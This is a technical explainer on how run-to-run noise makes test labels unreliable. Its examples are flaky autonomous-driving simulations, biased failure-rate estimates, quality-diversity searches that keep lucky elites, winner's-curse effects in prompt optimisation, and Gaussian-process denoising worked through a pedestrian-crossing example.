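| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks and a classical controller) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
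| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road | 0.9% | | | |

How often labels change depends on the test as much as on the simulator. With BeamNG's autopilot, the lane-keeping label changed in two thirds of the town tests and in fewer than 1% of the tests on the empty road.

Variation in a score does not always make the label unreliable. With Transfuser, 98 of the 100 tests had destination scores that varied by more than 5% of the largest spread in that set-up. But no verdict changed, because the largest spread was only 0.08 and no test had scores on both sides of the threshold.

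As with Larsen's flip rate, a test counts towards the 74.4% for BeamNG whether one run in ten gives a different label or five do. A single run therefore differed from the majority label somewhere between 7% and 37% of the time.

All this variation remained after Amini and colleagues had fixed the random seeds they could control and made each simulator wait for the driving software at every step. Pylot's and Transfuser's neural networks gave consistent outputs for the same inputs, so the variation probably came from the simulators or their communication with the driving software. For example, both simulators add random noise to the camera images, and small timing differences can change which image the software receives.

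Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, with ten runs of each. Only one test included something physically impossible, when the streets vanished and the car hung in the air. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, the driving looked ordinary but differed between runs, with a car hitting another vehicle in one run and missing it in the next. Discarding the physically impossible runs would therefore remove very little of the flakiness.

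Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found a similar problem with a newer driving system, TransFuser++. They cut the routes of CARLA's official benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each ten times. For each run they counted eight kinds of violation, such as collisions and running red lights, and called a scenario flaky if any count differed between runs. Of the 128 scenarios, 40 (31.3%) were flaky. This definition is broader than hard flakiness because a scenario with two collisions in one run and three in another counts as flaky, even though both runs fail. Collisions with other vehicles varied most, and collisions with pedestrians did not vary.

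Results varied for different reasons in two of their scenarios. In the flakiest one, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but a faulty collision sensor counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. The car's behaviour looked the same each time, so only measurement error changed the results. In another scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it got through safely, and in others it crashed or the two cars blocked each other. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in position grew into different outcomes. Averaging the collision counts in this scenario would make no more sense than averaging the paths of a robot that passes an obstacle on the left in some runs and on the right in others.

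They also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Each scenario produced the same result and the same vehicle paths every time. The MetaDrive tests used a simpler driving program and had no pedestrians, so the comparison can't show whether the simulator itself made the difference, but it shows that simulated driving tests can be fully repeatable.

### Deciding which tests to run again

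Running each test ten times instead of once can change what the tester finds. Amini and colleagues compared random testing with one run per test against the same method with ten runs per test, counting only the worst score of the ten. With Pylot, the number of tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66 in 1,000. In BeamNG, lane-keeping failures rose from 240 to 669.

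The method itself causes part of this increase. With normal noise, the worst of ten scores lies on average about 1.5σ below the mean, so a scenario that is safe by a margin of 1.5σ has an even chance of being recorded as a failure. That failure is a false alarm if the same randomness would not occur on a real road. Some of the counts are also hard to believe. For CARLA's autopilot, the ten-run method found 645 tests with a vehicle too close and the single-run method found none, yet only 66 tests in that set-up gave different verdicts across the ten runs. The other failing tests must have failed all ten times, so single runs should have found nearly 580 failures.

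To avoid rerunning every test, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to spot flaky tests from the test conditions and scores of a single run. A test counted as flaky if it showed noticeable soft flakiness on any of the four scores, so the classifiers predict whether scores vary widely between runs, not whether the verdict changes. The team used decision trees for the two CARLA set-ups and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for BeamNG.

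| Set-up | Share of predicted flaky tests that were flaky (precision) | Share of flaky tests found (recall) | Share found by simply running each test twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 89% | 93% | 37% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| BeamNG, town | 100% | 93% | 71% |

Running a test twice and comparing the scores never wrongly flags a test as flaky, but it misses many flaky tests because the two runs often agree by chance. The classifiers find far more of them. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.96 for the three set-ups.

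These scores look less impressive where most tests are flaky. At least 64.5% of the tests with CARLA's autopilot met the criterion, so labelling every test flaky would give an F1 score of at least 0.78. The same rule would score at least 0.81 in BeamNG but at most 0.59 with Pylot, which makes the Pylot result the most convincing.

When the classifiers decided which tests to repeat, random testing needed between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. It found worse driving than it did when each test was run once, but not as bad as when every test was run ten times. However, collecting the training data for each classifier first took 10,000 simulations. Amini and colleagues also warn that a classifier may not work with another simulator or driving system, so the method is mainly useful to a team that will use the same set-up for a long time.

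### Failures that appear in only one simulator

A simulator can give a test the same wrong label on every run. One way to look for such errors is to run the test in a different simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, did this for three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Each test was a winding road, and a run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane.

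MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and steers its search towards roads on which the car fails in both. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator not used in the search, and accepted a failure only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures passed this check, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched each simulator separately and compared the results afterwards, and 47% for a search in one simulator. The 47% comes from a harder check, because failures from one simulator had to recur in both of the others. MultiSim's failures had already passed part of that check during the search.

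On average, about half the failures found in a single simulator did not recur in the others, but the results varied widely between driving networks. With BeamNG and the Donkey simulator as the pair, 98.5% of failures were confirmed for one network and only 25.9% for another. For one network, the Udacity simulator alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best pair, but it also found many that the other simulators did not reproduce.

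Some disagreements had recognisable causes. In BeamNG, the car sometimes moved into the left lane when a short stretch of road led into a left turn, while in Donkey it stayed in its lane on the same road. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict where two simulators would disagree, and the roads it picked out lay mostly between the regions of passing and failing roads. Small differences between simulators, like random noise, matter most when a test only narrowly passes or fails.

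Comparing results across simulators is best at removing failures caused by the quirks of one program. Even when all the simulators agree on a failure, the car might not fail on a real road, because they may share a simplification. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, if that simulator is the most accurate.

Predicting whether two simulators will agree can also save time when one is fast and the other realistic. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) first ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict whether the verdicts would match. During testing, a scenario went to the fast simulator if the classifier was confident of a match, and to the realistic one otherwise. The confidence threshold matters because a failure that appears only in the realistic simulator goes unnoticed if the scenario never runs there, whereas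 one that appears only in the fast simulator just wastes some effort. Compared with using the realistic simulator alone, the method found 2.1 times as many failures that the realistic simulator confirmed, with 31% fewer realistic runs.

### Shortening a test that fails only sometimes

An engineer who wants to fix a fault needs a test that triggers it reliably. In Valle and colleagues' experiments with the elevator dispatcher, the small rover and the robot arm, shortened versions of failing tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did.

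Their method first runs the original test repeatedly, 30 times by default, and groups the failures to identify the target failure. It then removes parts of the test, such as some of the passengers or a stretch of the rover's route. The faster versions of the method use a single run to decide whether to keep each cut for now. Later, they run the shortened test another 30 times and check statistically whether the same failure occurs about as often and in the same way. If it does not, they return to an earlier version of the test.

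In one series of experiments with 30 runs per check, the final tests reproduced the failure in 95% to 100% of runs for the elevators, 93% to 100% for the rover and 75% to 99% for the robot arm. For the elevators, the cuts removed 83% to 96% of the running time before the failure.

Valle and colleagues propose that every extra step in a long run gives randomness another chance to send the system down a different path before it reaches the point of failure, but they did not test this directly. Selection could also play a part, because the method keeps versions that happened to fail often when it checked them. Luck cannot explain the highest rates, though, because a test that fails half the time has about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing all 30 runs.

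Using fewer runs per check saved time but sometimes produced a less reliable test. On one of the rover's circuits, the shortened tests reproduced the failure in 56% of runs when the method used ten runs per check, compared with every run when it used 30. For the elevators and the robot arm, ten runs did about as well as 30.

A shortened test is a different test input with its own behaviour rate. A rover might leave the track on one of five full laps, but on every run of a short stretch that starts from the same awkward position. The short test is then better for finding the fault, but the failure rate to report for the full lap is still one in five.

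## What wrong labels do to the results of a whole campaign

Positive and negative errors largely cancel when a tester averages 400 measured gaps, but not when the tester counts labels. The errors can then shift a failure rate in one direction, add nonexistent behaviours to a catalogue, and lead a search to keep the candidates with the luckiest runs. More runs do not fix any of these problems, and they make the last two worse.

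### Failure rates that settle on the wrong value

Pires and colleagues work through a standard example from structural engineering. A structure has a resistance R and has to withstand a demand S. Both vary normally, R with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and S with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The latent outcome is the difference R − S, and the structure fails when it is zero or less. This difference is also normal, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the true failure probability is

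Φ(−3) = 0.00135.

Now suppose that each measurement of the difference carries an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². The mean of the observations is still 3, but their variance grows to 1 + σ². The share of observations at or below zero becomes

Φ(−3/√(1 + σ²)).

| Noise variance σ² | Failure probability from noisy observations | Multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00135 | 1 |
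| 0.25 | 0.0037 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0072 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 12.6 |

More runs make the estimate more precise, but it converges on the value in the middle column. With a noise variance of 1, a million runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0167 to 0.0172, far above the true value of 0.00135. Pires and colleagues note that importance sampling and subset simulation, which find rare failures with fewer runs, converge on the same wrong value.

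The bias is upward because many more outcomes lie just on the safe side of the boundary than just on the failing side. Of a million structures in this example, about 1,350 really fail. Noise with a variance of 1 makes about 530 of those failures look safe and about 16,100 safe structures look like failures, so 95% of the recorded failures are false alarms.

If most runs fail, the bias reverses, because noise then mislabels more failures as passes than passes as failures. With a mean difference of −1 instead of 3, the true failure probability is 84%, and the same noise lowers the measured probability to 76%. Pires and colleagues write that noise generally raises the failure probability, which is right for the rare failures that reliability engineers study but not for every test.

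A similar calculation applies when a judge assigns labels without a score. If the true failure rate is p, and the judge wrongly flags a share a of the safe runs and misses a share b of the failures, the reported rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of passes and misses 1% of failures would report a failure rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when there are as many false alarms as missed failures.

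The size of the bias also depends on how steeply the outcome changes near the boundary. Pires and colleagues multiply the difference R − S by a positive constant γ. This never changes the sign of the difference, so the true failure probability stays at 0.135%, but a smaller γ makes the noise larger by comparison. With a noise variance of 1, the observed failure probability is 0.4% for γ = 2, 1.7% for γ = 1, 9% for γ = 0.5 and 38% for γ = 0.1. As γ approaches zero, the observed probability approaches 50%, the chance that the noise alone is negative. In a driving test, the outcome changes slowly if moving the pedestrian's starting point by several metres barely affects the gap. A wide range of scenarios then has a small margin, and noise can flip the label of any of them.

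In the structural example, a tester who knew σ could subtract the noise variance from the observed variance and recover the right answer. This works only because every variable is normally distributed. For other cases, Pires and colleagues use a surrogate model to estimate the latent outcomes before they count failures.

### Catalogues of behaviours the system does not have

Sometimes a tester wants to know which behaviours a system can show, and not how often it shows them. A category then counts in full after a single run, so one wrong label is enough to add it to the list. If each run has a probability q of landing in a category that the system never truly reaches, the chance that n runs report that category at least once is

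1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1%, the chance that the false category appears at least once is 63% after 100 runs, 87% after 200 and over 99% after 500. In 200 runs it would appear only about twice, so it would hardly affect any estimated rate. But if there were ten such categories, the tester's list after 200 runs would contain about nine behaviours that do not exist.

Tang and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition of reachability, which uses latent outcomes. If a campaign has tried the inputs x₁ to xₙ and there are M predefined categories, reachability is

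(number of different labels among φ(f(x₁)), …, φ(f(xₙ))) / M.

A tester sees only the labels φ(y₁), …, φ(yₙ) and can count the distinct ones. Early in a campaign, this count can be too low because a run that reaches a rare category may get a neighbouring category's label. Later runs can correct that omission, but they cannot remove a false category from the count. Normally distributed noise gives every category some chance of appearing, so the count would reach full coverage for any system in a long enough campaign.

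Suppose a campaign runs the same input 200 times and the latent outcome lies in the middle of a category 2σ wide. There is only one true behaviour, but the tester would report about 3.5 on average, because the categories on either side are almost certain to appear as well and each of the next two has a 24% chance. A finer grid adds more false behaviours to the catalogue. If the categories were only 1σ wide, the average would be about 6.5.

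A precaution that takes few extra runs is to repeat a test whenever it seems to reveal a new behaviour, and to list the behaviour only if it appears again. If the false category has a 1% chance on every run, this cuts the probability of listing it within 200 runs from 87% to 2%. The precaution works less well for inputs whose latent outcome lies just outside a category. Almost half of their runs land inside it, so about half of their false discoveries would pass the check. A search that rewards new behaviours or high scores tends to select such inputs.

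### How a search keeps its luckiest runs

Most research on this problem concerns MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity search that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It stores one solution, called the elite, in each cell of its behaviour grid. For a walking robot, the solution might be a controller, the behaviour might be where the robot ends up, and the score might be its speed. In each round, the algorithm picks stored controllers at random, makes slightly altered copies, and runs each copy once. It stores a copy in the cell that matches the behaviour observed in that run if the cell is empty or the copy scored higher than the elite there. Researchers use such searches to design robots and also, as *Extract-QD Framework* notes, to generate adversarial examples for testing AI models.

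Noise can make the score too high, put the controller in the wrong cell, or both. *Extract-QD Framework* gives the example of a sensor fault that makes a robot appear to walk on three legs when it is using all four. Walking on four legs is faster, so the controller takes the three-legged cell and no genuine three-legged controller can replace it. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, describe a controller that gets the robot to walk only 1% of the time. If its single run is one of the good ones, it stays in the collection. They also note that an erratic controller can enter several cells, so a seemingly diverse collection may consist of a few unreliable controllers stored many times.

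Such errors persist because plain MAP-Elites never re-evaluates an elite. A challenger can replace a lucky elite only by scoring higher, which often requires even more luck. If ten equally good controllers compete for one cell and their scores carry normal noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score will be on average 1.5σ above the true value. With 1,000 controllers, the average rises to 3.2σ, so a longer search exaggerates its results more.

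In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) measured how often elites end up in the wrong cell. They added normal noise to both the score and the behaviour in three tasks: a mathematical test function, a robot arm and a six-legged walking robot. Each grid had about 10,000 cells. When they ran each elite from plain MAP-Elites another 50 times, fewer than 20% of the elites belonged in the cell where the algorithm had stored them.

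Researchers call the collection that the algorithm returns the "illusory archive". To find out what it contains, they run every elite many times, place each one in a new grid according to its typical behaviour, and keep the best in each cell. *Extract-QD Framework* takes the median of 512 runs. The new grid, called the "corrected archive", usually has gaps where the original seemed full. This correction gives an accurate count of the behaviours found, but it can't help the search, which has already discarded genuine solutions in favour of lucky ones.

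### Running each candidate several times

The simplest remedy is to run every new candidate a fixed number of times and use the averages, but this means fewer candidates can be tested. *Extract-QD Framework* allows each method 1,024 runs per round, enough for 1,024 new controllers with one run each but only 32 with 32 runs each. Averaging over 32 runs reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

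Even with averaging, the search can still keep some candidates because of lucky results. *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) tested 1, 10 and 100 runs per candidate on a mathematical function with noise in both score and behaviour. In all three versions, the number of filled cells in the corrected archive and their total quality declined as the search went on, because unstable solutions gradually took over. The version with 100 runs held up best. Stopping early could limit the damage, but finding the right moment would take many extra runs.

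Averaging can also reject imperfect candidates that a search needs to reach better ones. Fixed resampling does badly at finding controllers that walk a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to different places. Flageat and colleagues suggest that reliable controllers are rare and surrounded by fragile ones that often make the robot fall, so a search that discards every fragile controller may never reach the reliable ones. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the better results on this task from methods that at first run a new candidate only once or twice.

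With some kinds of noise, averaging a few repeated runs gives worse results than using a single run. Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023), in *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains*, built a task in which a small share of runs, the strays, land far from the rest. Plain MAP-Elites did better on it than a version that averaged 30 runs. If 3% of runs are strays, about 60% of 30-run averages include at least one, and on a fine grid one stray can be enough to move the average into another cell.

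The same benchmark includes noise so large that no practical number of repeats would help. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with σ above 0.1, most averages of fewer than 100 runs fall in the wrong cell. If the behaviours are on a scale from 0 to 1, each cell is 0.01 wide, and at σ = 0.1, averaging 100 runs only reduces the noise to that width. According to the formulas for categories with two edges, about 86% of two-dimensional averages would still get the wrong label.

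### Spending the repeats where they matter

Most candidates are clearly worse than the current elite, so repeating them wastes runs. Justesen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive sampling. A challenger is rejected as soon as its average score falls below the elite's, and it replaces the elite in its cell only if it is still ahead after as many runs as the elite has had. Each time a challenger loses a comparison, the elite gets another run, so the candidates that survive longest have been tested the most.

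As evidence accumulates, an elite's average behaviour may fall in a different cell. The algorithm then moves the elite, and the next best solution stored for the old cell replaces it. Justesen and colleagues got better results with ten stored solutions per cell than with one, but storing 100 brought no further gain. Their method gave the best total quality on the mathematical function when only the score was noisy. On a simulated two-legged walker, running every candidate ten times did slightly better, but they ran that experiment only once.

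Moving misplaced elites matters a great deal. Flageat and Cully also tested a version of adaptive sampling that keeps each elite in the cell where its first run landed, and it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Extra runs confirmed that these elites had high scores, which protected them from lucky challengers even though they were in the wrong cells. In plain MAP-Elites, a lucky challenger can replace a misplaced elite. Testers who rerun a surprising result should therefore recheck its behaviour label as well as its score.

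Flageat and Cully introduced deep grids, which need no repeated runs. Each cell holds up to 50 controllers instead of one. A new controller enters the cell where its run landed and, if the cell is full, replaces a random occupant regardless of score. Controllers with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A controller that belongs in its cell tends to produce similar copies that land there too, while copies of a misplaced controller mostly land elsewhere, so over many rounds the correctly placed controllers replace the misplaced ones. In the three noisy tasks, about 20% of the cells were wrong, compared with more than 80% for plain MAP-Elites. The comparison slightly favours deep grids, because each of their cells is evaluated by averaging over several occupants.

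In effect, a deep grid uses runs of similar controllers in place of repeated runs of the same controller. This fails when the noise is large relative to the cell size, because even copies of a well-placed controller then land in different cells. *Extract-QD Framework* confirmed this on the robot arm with noisy positions and on the Ant.

*Extract-QD Framework* also introduces Extract-ME, a method that uses a quarter of each round's runs to retest elites. With 128 runs per round, 96 go to new controllers and 32 to stored ones. The algorithm takes the chosen elites out of the grid, runs them again, adds the results to their records and puts them back in the cells that match their new averages. It stores up to eight controllers per cell and retests the top-ranked ones most often. Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method on each of four simulated robot tasks, and it beat all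 of them on the Ant task. On three other tasks, a more advanced search algorithm also improved when some of its runs went to retesting instead of new candidates, with the total number of runs unchanged.

All these methods try to estimate a controller's behaviour more accurately. ARIA, the method in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, changes the controllers themselves so that they behave more consistently. It takes a finished collection, adjusts each controller so that it lands in its own cell more often, and then works outwards to fill the empty cells. To measure the result, the researchers estimated each controller's probability of landing in its own cell and added up these probabilities. The highest possible total was 1,024, the number of cells.

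| Method | Robot arm | Ant | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, one run per candidate | 319 | 13 | 20 |
| MAP-Elites, average of 32 runs | 254 | 33 | 124 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites collection | 653 | 454 | 562 |

If someone ran every controller in the plain MAP-Elites collection for the Ant once, only about 13 would be expected to land in their assigned cells. The search that produced the collection used 430 million runs, so a shortage of data was not the cause. On the arm, the noise is the same for every position, so ARIA could make its controllers more consistent only by moving them towards the middle of their cells, where they are farthest from the edges.

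ARIA needs hundreds of millions of runs, so it can't be used on most systems that are slow to run. It also replaces the original test inputs with new ones. This helps someone who wants a set of dependable behaviours, but not a tester who needs to know how the system behaves on the original inputs.

### The same luck in searches over language-model prompts

Developers now use similar searches to improve systems built on language models. A program changes a prompt or a chain of model calls, tests the change on a small set of tasks, and keeps it if the score rises. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), an evolutionary search over code-writing pipelines ran each candidate once on 25 problems per round, so one lucky answer raised a candidate's score by four percentage points. When the researchers retested the main configurations with five runs each, scores fell by 5–7%. The search that had reported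 the highest score did not produce the pipeline that did best on retesting.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, explain how such a search can accept harmful changes. A change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error will still appear to be an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the error averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the recorded gain is about half a standard deviation on average.

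In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the search never used. When the search used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of this noise comes from which questions are in the small set rather than from variation between runs, but choosing the highest score inflates the result in the same way for both.

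The exaggeration was just as clear when the search began with a good instruction, which left little room for real improvement. In a search that used 16 questions, a newer Qwen model appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its accuracy on unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. When GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, started from its own best program, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

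Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a change: a standard significance test, a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the questions, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. Over a whole search, none of them beat keeping the highest scorer. On question classification, the significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

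Afterwards, Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions the search had not used, which took a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

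## Fitting a model to noisy outcomes and reading the label from it

Deep grids use runs of similar controllers in place of repeated runs of the same one. A Gaussian process, a widely used surrogate model, does something similar by explicitly calculating an estimate of each latent outcome from all the runs, usually giving nearby runs more weight.

### How similar tests inform one another

Suppose the tester at the crossing now varies the pedestrian's walking speed, running the simulation once at each of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second. The observed gaps are 1.30, 0.92 and 1.10 metres. With the threshold still at 1.00 metre, the single-run labels are "safe", "near miss" and "safe".

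A small change in walking speed should change the latent gap only slightly, whereas the noise is drawn afresh in every run. If σ is still 0.20 metres, a low reading between two higher ones may well be noise. It would be stronger evidence of a small gap if the readings on either side were low too.

To turn this into a calculation, the tester needs to say how strongly outcomes at different inputs are related. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here the variables are the latent gaps at all possible walking speeds. Before seeing any data, the tester chooses a prior mean μ, say 1.2 metres, and a kernel, which is a function that gives the covariance between the latent outcomes at two inputs. A common choice is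 the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = τ² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The prior standard deviation τ measures how far the latent gap might be from the prior mean. With τ = 0.3 metres, the tester expects about 95% of latent gaps to lie between 0.6 and 1.8 metres. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the outcome can change much. With ℓ = 0.3 metres per second, the latent gaps at two walking speeds have a correlation of 0.80 if the speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second, 0.41 if they differ by 0.4, and 0.01 if they differ by 0.9.

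The squared-exponential kernel assumes a very smooth curve. Pires and colleagues use the Matérn 5/2 kernel, which allows rougher ones. With the same length scale, it lowers the correlation at a difference of 0.2 from 0.80 to 0.73.

When a test has several inputs, each can have its own length scale, and an input that hardly affects the outcome gets a long one. Rasmussen and Williams used 21 length scales to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from the positions, velocities and accelerations of all seven joints. On new data, the squared error was 1.1% of the torque's variance, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a physics model that treated the arm as rigid. Inputs don't have to be numbers, as long as a kernel can compare them. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues compare molecules by their shared structural features.

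### The calculation for one walking speed

Let y be the list of observed gaps, K the table (matrix) of covariances between the inputs that the tester has run, and k(x) the list of covariances between those inputs and a new input x. The latent outcome at x then has a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance s²(x):

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

s²(x) = τ² − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Statisticians call m(x) the posterior mean because it combines the prior with the data. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each run's variance and leaves the covariances between runs unchanged. Two runs at the same input share a latent outcome but have independent noise. In the *Gaussian Process Regression* chapter of the textbook *Surrogates*, Gramacy (2020) therefore warns against adding the noise term to the covariance between such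 runs.

For the three crossing runs, τ² is 0.09 and σ² is 0.04. The covariance is 0.072 between neighbouring speeds and 0.037 between the outer two, so

K + σ²I =

| | 1.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.072 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.130 |

To estimate the gap at 1.2 metres per second, the tester needs a weight for each run. The outer two speeds are equally far from 1.2, so they share a weight a, and the middle run gets a weight b. Multiplying the matrix by the weights has to give the covariances with the target, 0.072, 0.090 and 0.072, which leaves two equations:

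0.167a + 0.072b = 0.072

0.144a + 0.130b = 0.090.

The solution is a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 0.41. The readings differ from the prior mean by +0.10, −0.28 and −0.10 metres, so the estimate is

1.2 + 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.41 × 0.28 − 0.25 × 0.10 ≈ 1.09 metres.

The variance is 0.09 − 0.0736 = 0.0164, and the standard deviation is about 0.13 metres. The raw label was "near miss", but the denoised label is "safe". The chance that the latent gap is really below 1.00 metre is

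Φ((1.00 − 1.09)/0.13) ≈ 25%.

The neighbouring runs affect the estimate even though their deviations from the prior mean cancel out. With only the middle reading and no prior, the chance of a near miss would be 66%. Adding the prior would lower the chance to 49% and give the reading a weight of 0.69. The two neighbours reduce that weight to 0.41 because they are further evidence that the gap is close to the prior mean.

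The three weights add up to 0.92, so the prior mean gets the remaining 0.08. A poor guess at the prior mean therefore makes little difference here. Setting it to the average of the readings, 1.11 metres, would raise the chance of a near miss only from 25% to 27%.

The same fit gives estimates at the other speeds, including one that the tester never ran:

| Walking speed | Observed gap | Estimated latent gap | Standard deviation | Chance of a near miss |
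|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.19 m | 0.15 m | 11% |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.92 m | 1.09 m | 0.13 m | 25% |
| 1.3 m/s | no run | 1.06 m | 0.13 m | 31% |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.07 m | 0.15 m | 32% |

A near miss is now most likely at 1.4 metres per second, although the reading there was above the threshold. Both that reading and its nearest neighbour were below the prior mean, whereas the low reading at 1.2 metres per second has a high one on its other side. At speeds far from any run, such as 2.5 metres per second, the estimate returns to the prior mean of 1.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

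The formula for s²(x) does not contain the readings, so when the settings τ, σ and ℓ are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tester ran the system. Three very different gaps would give the same standard deviations as three similar ones. The readings affect the uncertainty only if the tester also uses them to estimate the settings.

### Passing through the readings or smoothing them

If the tester sets σ to zero, the formulas become those of an interpolating surrogate. The estimate at 1.2 metres per second becomes exactly 0.92 metres, with a standard deviation of zero. The label goes back to "near miss", and the model now assigns it a probability of 1.

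Interpolation is the right choice for a simulator that always returns the same answer for the same input, and engineers originally used Gaussian processes mostly for such simulators. If the simulator is noisy, interpolation spreads the error in each reading to neighbouring inputs.

A model can interpolate without the tester intending it. Software often adds a tiny number, called jitter, to the diagonal of K so that the computer can invert the matrix reliably. Jitter goes in the same place as σ² but is far too small to smooth anything, so a tester should check that the noise term has a realistic size.

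### From an estimate to a label

The simplest denoised label is φ(m(x)), the category that contains the estimate. The posterior also gives a probability for every category. If a category runs from a lower edge a to an upper edge u, its probability is

Φ((u − m(x))/s(x)) − Φ((a − m(x))/s(x)).

Suppose the tester adds a separate label, "dangerous", for gaps below 0.85 metres. At 1.2 metres per second, the probabilities are 3% for "dangerous", 22% for "near miss" and 75% for "safe".

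With a single threshold, the category that contains the estimate is always the most probable one, but a narrow category between two wide ones can contain the estimate and still be less probable than its neighbours. Majority voting has the same problem, but here it depends on s(x) instead of σ, so it shrinks as data accumulate.

Rasmussen and Williams recommend choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the most probable one. They note that the losses can be unequal in safety-critical applications. At 1.2 metres per second, "safe" is about three times as probable as "near miss", so the tester should report "near miss" if overlooking one is more than about three times as bad as raising a false alarm.

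The tester can also withhold the label until one category is probable enough. Tang and colleagues take a similar precaution when they search for images of different handwritten digits, although they use the confidence of an image classifier instead of a Gaussian process. They count a digit as discovered only if the classifier is more than 99% confident of it. If the tester at the crossing required a probability of 95%, all the speeds in the table would stay undecided.

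Running the undecided test again reduces the uncertainty. Pires and colleagues give the variance at an input after one more run there:

new s² = s²σ² / (s² + σ²).

At 1.2 metres per second, one more run would lower the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.11 metres. If the estimate stayed at 1.09, the chance of a near miss would fall from 25% to 21%, and it would take 13 more runs to get it below 5%. New readings would change the estimate, so this is only a planning figure. An outcome close to a boundary still takes many runs to label, even when the model also uses readings from neighbouring points.

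Labels from a surrogate can also correct a failure rate. Pires and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to noisy outputs in their example with resistance and demand, then counted failures on its posterior mean. The resulting estimate approached the true failure probability at every noise level they tried. About 100 runs were enough without noise, but the larger noise levels needed at least 1,000 to 10,000. This was a favourable case, because the latent outcome was simply the difference between two inputs and the noise was normally distributed and equally large everywhere.

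### Uncertainty about the outcome or about the next run

A Gaussian process can answer two questions about an input: what is the latent outcome, and what would another run show? The best estimate is the same for both, but another run would bring fresh noise. Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *GP-SUM. Gaussian Process Filtering of non-Gaussian Beliefs*, a study of how robots can keep track of the objects they push, give the variance for a new observation as

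s²(x) + σ².

For the crossing at 1.2 metres per second, the variance of the next observed gap is 0.0164 + 0.04 = 0.0564, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 metres. The next run therefore has a 36% chance of showing a near miss, compared with a 25% chance that the latent gap is a near miss.

If the noise is measurement error, the label should use the 25%. More data will push that figure towards 0 or 100%, because the latent gap lies on one side of the threshold. More data won't do the same to the other figure, because even if the latent gap were known to be exactly 1.10 metres, 31% of new runs would still show a near miss.

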